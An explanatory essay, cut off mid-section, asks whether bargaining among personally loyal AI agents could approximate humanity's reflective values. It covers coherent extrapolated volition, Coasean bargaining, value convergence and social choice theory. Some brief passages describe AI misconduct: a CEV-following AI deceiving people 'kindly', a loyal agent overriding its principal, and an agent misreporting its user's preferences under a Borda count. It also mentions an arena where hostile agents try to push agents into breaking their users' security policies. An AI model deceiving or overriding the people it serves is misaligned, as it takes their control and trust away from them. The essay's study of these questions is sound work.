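# Would bargaining among many personally loyal AI agents converge on shared reflective values?

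## The hope that bargaining agents could stand in for humanity's considered values

AI alignment, the effort to build artificial intelligence that does what people want, faces an old political problem. People want different things, and many of them want things they would stop wanting if they knew more. Researchers have proposed two broad approaches. In the centralized approach, a single very capable AI works out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, and acts on the answer. In the decentralized approach, each person has an AI agent that acts only for them, and the agents bargain when the people they serve disagree.

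The hope is that bargains among personal agents would come close to what people would have chosen after careful thought. If they did, nobody would have to work out humanity's considered values centrally. A *personal agent* is an AI system that acts for one person, its *principal*, and is designed to be loyal to them. Someone's *reflective values* are what that person would want after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and thinking them through.

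### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gave the centralized idea its best-known form and its name, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Extrapolating a person's volition means using a model of that person to predict what they would choose from a better position.

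Missing facts are the easy case, but Yudkowsky also wants to know what people would choose if they had more time and were smarter. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler rig after another week's thought. He also wants to account for the kind of people they would like to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people as growing up together, arguing with and influencing one another, because a person who reflected entirely alone would turn into someone else.

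Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in the online alignment reference Arbital, reduces the individual part to more knowledge, more arguments, more self-knowledge and some extra self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might let it go after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and sincerely believes the motive is kindness, might stop after seeing how much of the feeling was bitterness toward people who wear them. Self-control is the problematic element because it raises the question of which part of a person should control the rest.

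Yudkowsky gives three rough measures of how far to trust such predictions. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. The greater these are, the less the AI should act on the prediction, although a warning from a distant future self ("you will regret this") loses weight more slowly than a positive instruction does.

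All of that concerns one person, while "coherent" describes how everyone's wishes combine. Wishes cohere when many people's volitions strongly agree, are clear and predictable, and meet no strong opposition. The strength and clarity of a wish matter as well as the number of people who share it. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might offset a minor, muddled preference of 60%. Steering the world into one narrow future also takes far more agreement than ruling one out.

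People's wishes might fail to cohere even after all this. Yudkowsky argues that the AI should act only where they do cohere. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should not intervene there. If the calculation found no agreement on anything, even about staying alive, Arbital advises suspecting an error in the definition of volition before concluding that people share no wishes. Under the 2004 plan, an AI that finds people's wishes too chaotic stops visibly and safely instead of guessing.

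This seems sound as a safety rule, but it leaves many disputes unresolved, because much of politics resembles a disagreement over pizza toppings with higher stakes. If two neighbours disagree about noise, an AI that stays out of it in effect sides with the louder one. For such cases, Yudkowsky suggests what amounts to a rudimentary theory of bargaining. His example is someone who can bring only one kind of juice to two thirsty people. They should bring a kind both people like or, if there isn't one, find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide whose preference wins.

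Yudkowsky describes CEV as an initial dynamic, a first process for determining what process people would want next, rather than a permanent government. He does not recommend it for anyone's first powerful AI, because even terms like "know more" are complicated and hard to specify. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises the same difficulty as an objection, arguing that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It also objects on moral grounds that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception.

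In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a alternative to the difficult collective version, which was to extrapolate each person separately and give everyone their own wish. His answer bears directly on bargaining agents. He argues that a collective process can decide to hand power to individuals, but a system of individual wills has no way to turn itself back into a collective one. Somebody has to write the rules under which the individual wills interact, including who counts as an individual and what one may do to another, and any mistake in those rules would be permanent. His hardest example is a six-month-old infant, whose mind contains no wish to become an adult human. That idea comes from genes and parents, so a system that served only the infant's own volition might turn the infant into something very strange.

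The argument looks too strong as it stands, because agents that can bargain over noise can presumably also bargain over the rules of bargaining. But whoever does well under the existing rules has a reason to refuse to renegotiate them. This supports a weaker version of the argument, that the starting rules of a decentralized system will be hard to change and need a justification from outside the bargaining.

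### Agents that bargain

The decentralized picture relies on what Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that people with similar resources and loyal AI systems could copy any strategy an AI with alien goals might use to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes show that a player is not bound to lose by pointing out that the player could use the opponent's winning strategy.

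People can decide later what to use this flexible influence for, which matters a lot for reflective values because it gives them time to think. Alice and Bob, who disagree about what the future should look like, could let their agents compete for influence while they spend years considering what they want. In the meantime, the agents would need to understand Alice and Bob only well enough to keep each of them safe and influential, without a complete account of their values.

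Christiano expects agents with diverse aims to come close to efficient outcomes, in which every deal that would help everyone gets made. He makes an exception for failures of bargaining, and his discussion of Alice and Bob shows how these can arise. Early on, when neither knows who will end up stronger, both would promise to treat the other with respect. If they talk slowly while their agents compete fast, one of them may win before they reach that promise, and the winner no longer has the same reason to make it. The conversations through which Alice and Bob learn from each other also create opportunities for manipulation.

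The assumption may fail. Loyal agents may be slower than ruthless ones because their makers built in caution, or because they follow laws and customs that the others ignore. If its principal is making a mistake, a loyal agent must either defer and fall behind other agents, or override the principal and stop being loyal in the ordinary sense.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, the parties have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the agreement, and these transaction costs usually exceed what the deal is worth, so governments impose blunt rules. Krier thinks AI agents could cut the costs enough to make millions of small deals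 possible.

Krier's main example is a delivery truck. A family on a residential street has a child with asthma, so the family's agent sets a high price for diesel vehicles to enter. The truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour and either pays or goes round. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, every agent on the street drops its price, because the residents want her to get through. Larger conflicts need an additional mechanism. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, one homeowner could hold out for an absurd sum, so Krier has the homeowners pool their agents. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

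Krier describes two modes of negotiation. For things like delivery routes, willingness to pay determines the outcome. For the values of a community, each person has equal voting weight regardless of wealth. Deciding which disputes belong in which mode is harder than he suggests. He names neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, yet in the example of the ugly building, the developer pays the residents' price for it. If a poor street and a rich street cared equally about their surroundings, they would get different results in the payment mode but, other things equal, the same result in the voting mode.

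Krier acknowledges that bargaining cannot determine the rights people start with. Whether they begin with a right to make noise or a right to quiet is a collective choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics. He also relies on the state to enforce contracts and to prohibit what nobody should be able to buy, such as the release of a pathogen. Other people therefore set limits on how loyal a "personally loyal" agent can be. It serves the individual only within the terms of the company that supplies it, and those terms must in turn comply with the law.

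The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has begun to fund projects under a programme based on a similar picture. The programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026) by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, describes agents as faithful representatives that negotiate and check agreements for the people they serve, and it borrows Krier's truck as an example. Obadia and Greco say this requires agents that are aligned with their users' preferences, intelligent enough for the task, and able to coordinate with others who have competing goals and private information. ARIA works only on coordination, mostly through cryptography and secure hardware, because it thinks progress there is possible even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. Obadia and Greco speculate about applications such as a contract under which a borrower shows a lender a financial history and later receives proof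 that the lender has deleted it. In the Arena, a public testing ground, agents score points for finishing tasks and for following their users' security policies while hostile agents try to make them break those policies.

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Krier and ARIA make different claims. Only Yudkowsky aims at idealized values, and he makes them part of the target's definition. Christiano's assumption is about who keeps influence, so that people's later reflection can still matter; it does not imply that their reflection will agree. Krier claims that coordination would improve. He expects agents to follow their principals' values as those evolve, and he treats alignment as something people muddle through and never finally solve. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rejects the idea that AI should impose any particular idealized conception of the good life.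 ARIA's thesis is narrower still and concerns secure dealing. The strong hope that loyal agents would bargain their way to something like CEV therefore combines Yudkowsky's goal with Krier's mechanism, and neither of them vouches for that combination.

### When a bargain counts as a success

To see what a bargain can achieve with Krier's truck, suppose a detour would cost the delivery firm £4 and a household on the street would put up with the fumes for £1.

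If the household has a right to clean air, the truck goes round unless the two sides strike a deal. What each party gets without a deal is the *disagreement point*. Any fee between £1 and £4 leaves both better off than that. A change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, each in their own judgment, is a *Pareto improvement*. If the firm has the right to pass instead, the household would pay at most £1 to keep the truck away and the firm would want at least £4, so there is no deal. The truck drives down the street in both cases, so they are equally efficient. But the disagreement point determines who gains, because the household ends up as much as £3 ahead in the first case and breathes the fumes without compensation in the second.

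To judge whether a bargain matches humanity's considered values, we can compare it with an *idealized benchmark*, the outcome that a stated rule would select given everyone's reflective values. One such rule is that the truck takes whichever route costs the two parties least in total, counting each cost as a fully informed person would. In this example, the household doesn't know that diesel fumes are making its child's asthma worse. If it knew, it would want £10, and under this rule the truck should go round. Because it doesn't know, it accepts £2, and the outcome misses the benchmark even though both sides are pleased.

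A better-informed agent would fix that, but it would not help a family that already knows everything and has only £3 to spare. If the firm has the right of way and wants at least £4 to keep the truck away, the truck still comes through. A different rule, such as one that puts children's health first whatever the cost, would give yet another benchmark. Anyone who claims that bargaining "approximates" reflective values should state the rule that sets the benchmark, and the proposals above mostly do not.

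"Convergence" is also ambiguous. It can mean *value convergence*, in which people who began with different values come to hold the same ones. It can mean *compromise*, in which people settle on one outcome while their values still differ. Or it can mean that the outcome matches an idealized benchmark, however people reached it. Each of these can occur without the others.

In an example Arbital uses for a different purpose, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron. One puts it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other a million times lower. They could compromise on a figure in between, but both would be unhappy with it because each would think it false. They could instead accept a method, such as experiment, whose answer neither knows yet. Yudkowsky similarly offers CEV as a question people can agree to ask while they still disagree about the answer. If moral disagreements resemble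 this one, splitting the difference is a poor way to find out what anyone would want on reflection. But if they are more like the disagreement about pizza, there may be nothing further to find out, and a fair compromise is the best anyone can do.

Shared values can miss the benchmark too. Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to seek glorious deaths in battle. If every Greek had wanted this and every Greek's agent had bargained faithfully, the agents would have agreed at once. The result would have been a disaster, at least if the Greeks would later have changed their minds. An outcome can also match a benchmark without people's values moving any closer together. For example, a rule that lets people choose their own toppings can work without anyone changing their mind.

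### Where the hope could break

For bargaining agents to stand in for humanity's considered values, they must represent their principals faithfully, reflection must narrow the differences between people, and bargaining must reach a fair outcome despite the differences that remain. Compromise alone requires much less, since people can make deals without reflecting at all.

Krier says the hardest part of his scheme is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and showing that it is. One reason is that people do not have a finished list of wants for an agent to copy. According to an essay on the economics site Knowledge Problem, people discover their preferences by seeing outcomes and revising, so once bargaining becomes easy, the main constraints are telling the agent what you want and checking what it did.

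It is also unclear whether the agent should follow its principal's present wishes or their predicted reflective values. Following present wishes carries the principal's mistakes into the bargaining, as with the household that sold its air for £2. An agent that acts on predicted reflective values is running CEV for one person, which has most of the difficulties of running it for humanity. Yudkowsky thought that human helpers should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to on hearing the explanation. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users authorize a system to bring their actions into line with their higher goals, but hold that nobody should define those goals for them. Either rule keeps the agent honest, but also keeps it close to the person's current values, which may be some way from the ones CEV is meant to find.

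Reflection might help bargaining even where it doesn't make people's values more alike. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) presents theorems about agents who treat their own values as hypotheses open to revision. Under the theorems' conditions, refining those values can turn a conflict in which one side's gain is the other's loss into one where both can gain, and it widens the range of possible bargains so that each party expects strictly more. For example, two people fighting over a house may find that one wants the garden and the other wants the address, so they have something to trade even though they still want different things. The proofs assume that reflection takes almost no time or effort, which is optimistic for humans but perhaps less so for their agents. Philosophers disagree about whether reflection also makes values more alike.

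Bargaining can fail even if every agent is perfectly faithful and every principal has thought hard. As the truck example showed, the outcome depends heavily on who holds which right and who has money. Having more parties can also make bargaining harder. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that spreading power among more people increases what they can gain by trading, but that millions of independent parties, with no way to compel contributions, may never collect those gains because each would rather let the others contribute. A badly chosen disagreement point can be dangerous as well as unfair. In a note added to Arbital's entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that a parliamentary version of CEV, with a randomly chosen dictator as the fallback, could let a spiteful 1% of the population take the whole future in exchange for not ruining it.

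## Philosophical arguments about whether reflection brings values together

If careful thought made people's values more alike, personal agents would have less to bargain over, and it would matter less which of their principals had money or held the rights. If it made their values differ more, the agents would still need a compromise, but there might be no shared reflective view for it to match.

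### The case for convergence

Many moral disagreements are partly disagreements about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. One might think relatives will pressure frail patients, while the other trusts the safeguards. *Position* cites UNICEF's estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. This belief is also at least partly factual, and some of those adults would presumably change their minds if convinced that children turn out as well without it.

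Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. For example, someone might believe that nobody should have to pay for other people's risky choices, and also that mountain rescue should be free. They would have to revise one of these beliefs, though logic doesn't determine which.

AI advice could remove much of both kinds of error. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI eventually to reason about ethics better than any human, and to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If moral disagreement persists because the subject is too hard for human brains, better reasoners might end it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that even humans and AI systems might agree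 on some moral judgments, because both could test them against reasons and counterexamples and check them for consistency.

Agreement that came from AI advice would be easy to misread, though. *Justice After Identity* (2026) considers using language models for reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. It warns that models may write polished reconciliations of views that still conflict, or fall back on safe abstractions that never settle whose interests must give way. If a billion people consulted the same model and then agreed, the model's habits might explain their agreement better than its arguments.

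History gives some support to the hope. Over the last few centuries many societies have turned against slavery and come to favour civil rights and democracy, and most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, covers 150 unwritten rules about everyday behaviour. The rules have loosened but still differ between societies, which can change in the same direction without becoming more alike.

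Differences between countries widened on 27 of 40 values between 1981 and 2022, according to World Values Survey data from 76 countries. For example, between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Even where values did converge, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that wisdom was the cause. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Liberal values may have spread because industrial economies reward liberal societies, in which case the trend could stop once human labour loses its economic value. Outside pressure can also change what people sincerely believe. After the US government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890,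 and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moral progress has often depended on protests and strikes by mistreated people, but chickens cannot protest, and someone could design digital minds that never complain.

History is weak evidence about whether reflection brings values together, because so much of the change had causes other than reflection.

### Why present agreement may not last

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to see accurately what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They also assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so a small difference in values can mean losing almost all of it.

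They take limited reassurance from present agreement, because people with very different outlooks all favour health, wealth and autonomy, which help with almost any goal. Hedonists, who think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, want to cure malaria. So do people who think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. For now the two groups can pursue much the same goals. With far more powerful technology, the hedonist's ideal might become an undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the other group would see little good in it. At some point the two groups run out of shared goals, and pursuing one group's remaining goals prevents the other from achieving its own.

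They also think people agree partly because they have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Technology will give people more ways to diverge, since they may alter their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

How persuasive this is depends on what, if anything, steers the walkers. Suppose a person's view is a point on a line, and each year of reflection moves it one step left or right at random. If two people start at the same point, the typical distance between them after *n* years is √(2*n*) steps, which is about 14 after a century and 141 after 10,000 years. Now suppose each year also draws both of them a tenth of the way towards a common point, because some arguments are better than others. The typical distance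 then levels off at about 3 steps. But if each is drawn towards the outlook they grew up with, they end up about as far apart as their upbringings were.

### Moral truth as a source of agreement

Values might converge because reflection leads people toward moral truth. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and antirealists deny this. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence faces problems on either view.

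If moral realism is true, good reasoners may well arrive at the same beliefs. But the truth would probably strike most people as strange, and they might not act on it. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that sincerely believing an act is wrong gives a person at least some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people have a reason to avoid learning the truth, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If externalists are right that someone can believe an act is wrong and not care, everyone might accept the truth without changing how they act.

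If antirealism is true, there are no independent moral facts for people to converge on. The simplest alternative is to define the better outcome, relative to each person, as the one that person prefers. Everyone prefers that they themselves not starve, so preferences conflict from the start. A more sophisticated version uses each person's reflective values, which are the product of some process of idealization. People would then agree if they all had to follow one objectively correct process. But someone who doubts that there is an objectively correct morality has little reason to believe in an objectively correct way of reflecting. If people each choose their own process, there is no obvious reason to expect them to reach the same values.

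The realist half of this argument seems weaker because it relies on the prediction that moral truth would be alien to us. That prediction is open to doubt, since people have adopted moral conclusions their ancestors would have found bizarre. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves mention a form of realism on which having a good experience inclines people to believe it is good, which would link moral truth to motivation.

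People's values might also converge for reasons other than truth. *Against Coercion* (2026) names evolutionary convergence as a second possible source of values that humans and artificial agents could both discover, but advises against relying on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a related process in which people who care about the distant future save more, and so gain control of more of the world's wealth. That would make values more uniform without changing anyone's mind, and it could favour patient fanatics as easily as patient altruists.

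For antirealists, the obvious possible source of convergence is human nature, which might lead humans to converge with one another even if aliens would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either broad convergence among all kinds of beings or hardly any convergence at all. They argue that shared human preferences are too unspecific to lead everyone to the same narrow target.

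### What facts and logic leave open

They call the choices that remain "free parameters". Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness. They must still agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. Other people will disagree about whether anything besides welfare matters, and how to trade one good against another.

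Two people can value the same thing and still choose differently, without either making a mistake, if their values take different mathematical forms. Say Amir counts every happy life equally, while Beth thinks each tenfold increase in the number of happy lives adds the same amount of value. They can choose either a million happy lives for certain or a coin toss that yields a thousand or ten million. Amir expects about five million lives from the toss, so he takes it. Beth scores the certain option at 6, because a million is 10⁶, and the toss at 5, the average of 3 and 7, so she declines it.

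People can reflect on their values in different ways. They must decide how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition, which arguments should persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. The person who believed both that mountain rescue should be free and that people should pay for their own risks faces such a choice.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, shows how much can depend on such choices. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If an altruist learns that it would work on them too, it is unclear whether their ideal self should have read it, because they would see the book as brainwashing before reading it and as insight afterwards. Giving the ideal self "full information" doesn't help much, because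 the order in which someone reads books and has experiences may affect the values they end up with. Full information might also turn them into something unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain urging him to build machines that compute something he cannot understand, rather than have a world of happy puppies.

He also asks which attitudes should determine the procedure for reflection. If people rely on their present attitudes, they may be torn about how to reflect, and they can no longer discover that they chose badly. If they rely on their idealized attitudes, the choice is circular, and a successful brainwashing would count as a valid procedure because its victim would endorse it.

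In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel raises related problems for ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want for them. Sobel doubts that one adviser could know from the inside what every possible life is like. For example, an adviser who knows about other ways of living cannot experience the life of an Amish person who has never heard of them. If the adviser tries out lives one after another, their standards may change along the way, and it is unclear which stage to trust. The adviser might even find the original person's life so limited that they would recommend ending it.

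A commenter on a LessWrong article that crazy88 co-wrote replied that CEV had always been meant to examine a spread of possible selves. The commenter thought Bostrom's idea of a parliament was the best model of this so far. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about too many voices, but a parliament needs seats and voting rules. A personal agent would have to settle a dispute among one person's possible selves before it could bargain with anyone else.

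Carlsmith allows that those idealized selves might still agree about a good deal. He can plausibly imagine hardly any version of himself that would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. Idealization may therefore be better at ruling out options than at choosing the best of those that remain. This fits Yudkowsky's view that it takes more agreement to steer the world into one narrow future than to rule one out.

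### People who do not want the advice

Even if reflection led everyone to the same values, people might still refuse to act on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests any special weight. Most people would buy the present anyway.

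People may also limit reflection in advance. Politicians pick advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and someone with strong religious or environmental commitments might instruct an AI adviser in the same way. Explaining the arguments helps only to a limited extent. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

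Greater wealth might make people more willing to do good, because once they have everything they want for themselves, even a weak altruistic wish could be enough to determine how they use the rest. But current giving by billionaires is not encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate it at about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what billionaires' fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

The best reply is that some people want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and would change course if they learned they were wrong. They also don't need to trust a distant future self, because they can judge one argument at a time. That makes reflection less alarming, but a series of steps that each seem reasonable can still lead to values the person would have rejected at the start. Carlsmith thinks people aren't obliged to adopt certain values now just because they would come to hold them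 under ideal conditions. They can treat their possible selves as advisers and decide how much weight to give the advice.

### What a loyal agent would bargain for

A personal agent therefore has to choose between serving its user's present wishes and serving her reflective values. Suppose Ruth lives beside a poultry farm that needs her consent to expand and will pay up to £1,000 for it. At present she minds only the smell and would accept £200. After a year of learning and thinking about how hens live, she would refuse anything under £5,000. An agent loyal to her present wishes will sell her consent for between £200 and £1,000, while one loyal to her reflective values will turn the farm down.

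Either choice could feel like a betrayal. If the agent refuses, Ruth loses several hundred pounds over a concern she doesn't have and may never acquire. If it accepts, she may later be horrified by an agreement she cannot undo. The agent can only predict what she would think after reflection, and another reasonable way of reflecting might lead her to a different view.

A further difficulty arises if some agents serve people's present wishes and others serve the values people would hold on reflection. Suppose reflection would instead make Ruth more generous towards the farmer. Her reflective agent would ask for less, while the farmer's agent, serving the farmer's present wishes, would still try to get as much money as possible. People whom reflection would make more generous would do worse than people whose agents serve present wishes, so they would have a reason to switch to that kind of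 agent.

It isn't clear that a loyal agent should pursue its principal's own good. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks what we should promote on someone's behalf when we take them into account morally, and notes that consequentialists have typically answered "well-being". But a father might prefer to spend his savings on his daughter's education even if a holiday would do him more good. An agent that bargained for his well-being would be working against something he cares about more.

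Laukkonen and colleagues would let users choose whether a system only follows instructions or supports their long-term development. This respects people's authority over their own lives, but they would choose based on their present values, so the people whom reflection would change most may be the least likely to ask for it. People's wishes about their AI systems can also conflict. According to *Position*, users say that honesty is among the qualities they value most in AI, but then reward AI systems for agreeing with them.

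A sensible middle course is for the agent to follow Ruth's present wishes, tell her what she might come to regret, and look for agreements she can reverse. For example, it could offer the farm her consent for two years. The farm would pay less for that, since it could not count on keeping the new sheds. Ruth can decide now whether to accept less money in exchange for room to reflect.

### Living together without converging

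Some writers think convergence is the wrong thing to hope for. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that a society has a common goal hidden by misunderstanding. They argue that societies work despite differences that discussion cannot remove, because they have ways of resolving conflict. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate in a given setting, which people maintain by showing approval and disapproval. Aiming for common values could do harm if it meant one group imposing its own on the rest.

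Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, call the opposing assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, rational agents would end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which a geometer can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a patchwork quilt, in which communities keep their different patterns, and courts, traffic laws, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch them together.

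Krier is one of the paper's authors, so his scheme for bargaining agents comes from someone who does not expect people's values to converge.

The paper also questions whether better information would settle factual disputes, because communities differ over what counts as a good argument. Some rely on repeatable experiments, others on sacred texts or the wisdom of elders, so an AI adviser that convinces one group may not convince another. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that some disputes are partly about which facts matter. Two people could agree on how many patients a euthanasia law would relieve and how many it would put under pressure, and still disagree about the law.

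Even one person's values may have no complete ranking. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, which holds that some conflicts between genuine values cannot be resolved without sacrificing something important. If Berlin was right, two people could both reflect perfectly well and still make different sacrifices.

Leibo and colleagues say the evidence shows that some disagreements persist through more education, information and time to think. A defender of convergence can reasonably reply that nobody has yet reflected for very long, with excellent advice and free from social pressure, so persistent disagreement today is weak evidence about where such reflection would end. But that is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of agreement. Leibo and colleagues accept that information and discussion could resolve some disputes, and they would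 rather study whether people converge than assume it.

A more serious objection is that coexistence is too low a standard. The 2025 paper recognises that coercion, self-interest and inertia can all hold a society together, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour. A caste system might run smoothly for centuries, and judging it requires some standard beyond people managing to live together. In reply, Leibo and colleagues point to widely held norms against extreme acts such as war crimes. They defend these norms as human achievements that protect pluralism, and add that anyone who claims to know the one correct standard may use it to override everyone else. That danger is real, but recognising it doesn't settle what a bargaining agent should do about a bad norm that most of the community accepts.

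Rawls takes a position in between. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes him as starting from the fact that reasonable people hold incompatible religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. He looks for principles of justice that each of them can endorse from within their own doctrine, and calls the result an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because faith must be freely given, and an atheist because people should think for themselves, so they agree on the rule without agreeing on the deeper values behind it. Rawls adds a duty of civility, which requires citizens to justify their use of political power by appeal to the shared principles.

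Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe might tolerate each other because neither could win, and whichever grew stronger would have reason to stop. Bargaining agents would more naturally produce a *modus vivendi*, since what each side accepts depends on how it would fare if talks failed. An overlapping consensus would survive a change in the balance of power because people support the rules for moral reasons of their own.

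Rawls's overlapping consensus still requires some convergence. People must all care enough about fairness to want rules that others can accept, and Rawls counts only reasonable doctrines. Someone who wants the state to enforce their religion is outside the consensus, but a bargaining system would have to deal with them anyway.

### How exact the agreement has to be

Much of the pessimism about convergence comes from assuming that a good future is a very narrow target. If it is, two people who agree on nearly everything may each regard the other's ideal as almost worthless. Without that assumption, Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments still show that reflection would leave disagreements, but those might matter much less. They accept that shared priorities could run out only very far from today's world. Residents arguing over trucks need to agree about asthma and sleep, but not about the best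 possible experience.

For everyday bargains, then, even partial convergence would be valuable, and correcting factual mistakes might achieve a lot of it. But when decisions are hard to reverse and affect the distant future, the free parameters could determine almost everything. The dispute with Leibo and colleagues depends more on whether good arguments move people from different traditions in the same direction, and on whether a peaceful settlement must meet any standard besides being accepted. Agents that serve people faithfully will also bargain for their reflective values only if people give those values some authority over what they want now.

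## What social choice theorems rule out and what they leave open

If people still hold different values after reflecting, working out what humanity as a whole wants requires a rule for combining those values. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Its most famous results are negative, and critics of CEV have used them to argue that no satisfactory rule exists. These results are a weaker objection to bargaining, partly because bargaining is less ambitious.

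### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three neighbours must choose one use for an empty plot of land. The options are allotments (A), a basketball court (B) and a car park (C). Their rankings are:

1. A over B over C
2. B over C over A
3. C over A over B

If they vote on two options at a time, A beats B because the first and third neighbours prefer it. B beats C with the votes of the first and second, and C beats A with the votes of the second and third. Each neighbour's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever option they build, two of the three neighbours would have preferred the same alternative.

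The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this paradox in 1785. It gives whoever sets the order of votes power over the result. If the neighbours vote on A against B first and then put the winner against C, they get a car park. Starting with B against C gets them allotments, and starting with A against C gets them a basketball court.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a rule that turns people's rankings into a collective ranking:

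- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
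- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that with at least two people and three options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once: it accepts any set of individual rankings, it always produces a consistent group ranking, it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, no one person dictates the result, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Majority voting on pairs breaks the second condition, because a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Other familiar methods produce a consistent ranking but break the last condition, which also lets people gain by misreporting their preferences.

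### Why a loyal agent might misreport

One such method is the Borda count. With four options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, then two and one. Suppose two voters rank the options B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. But if the third voter's agent falsely puts B last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Jean-Charles de Borda is supposed to have replied that his scheme was for honest people when critics raised this problem in the eighteenth century.

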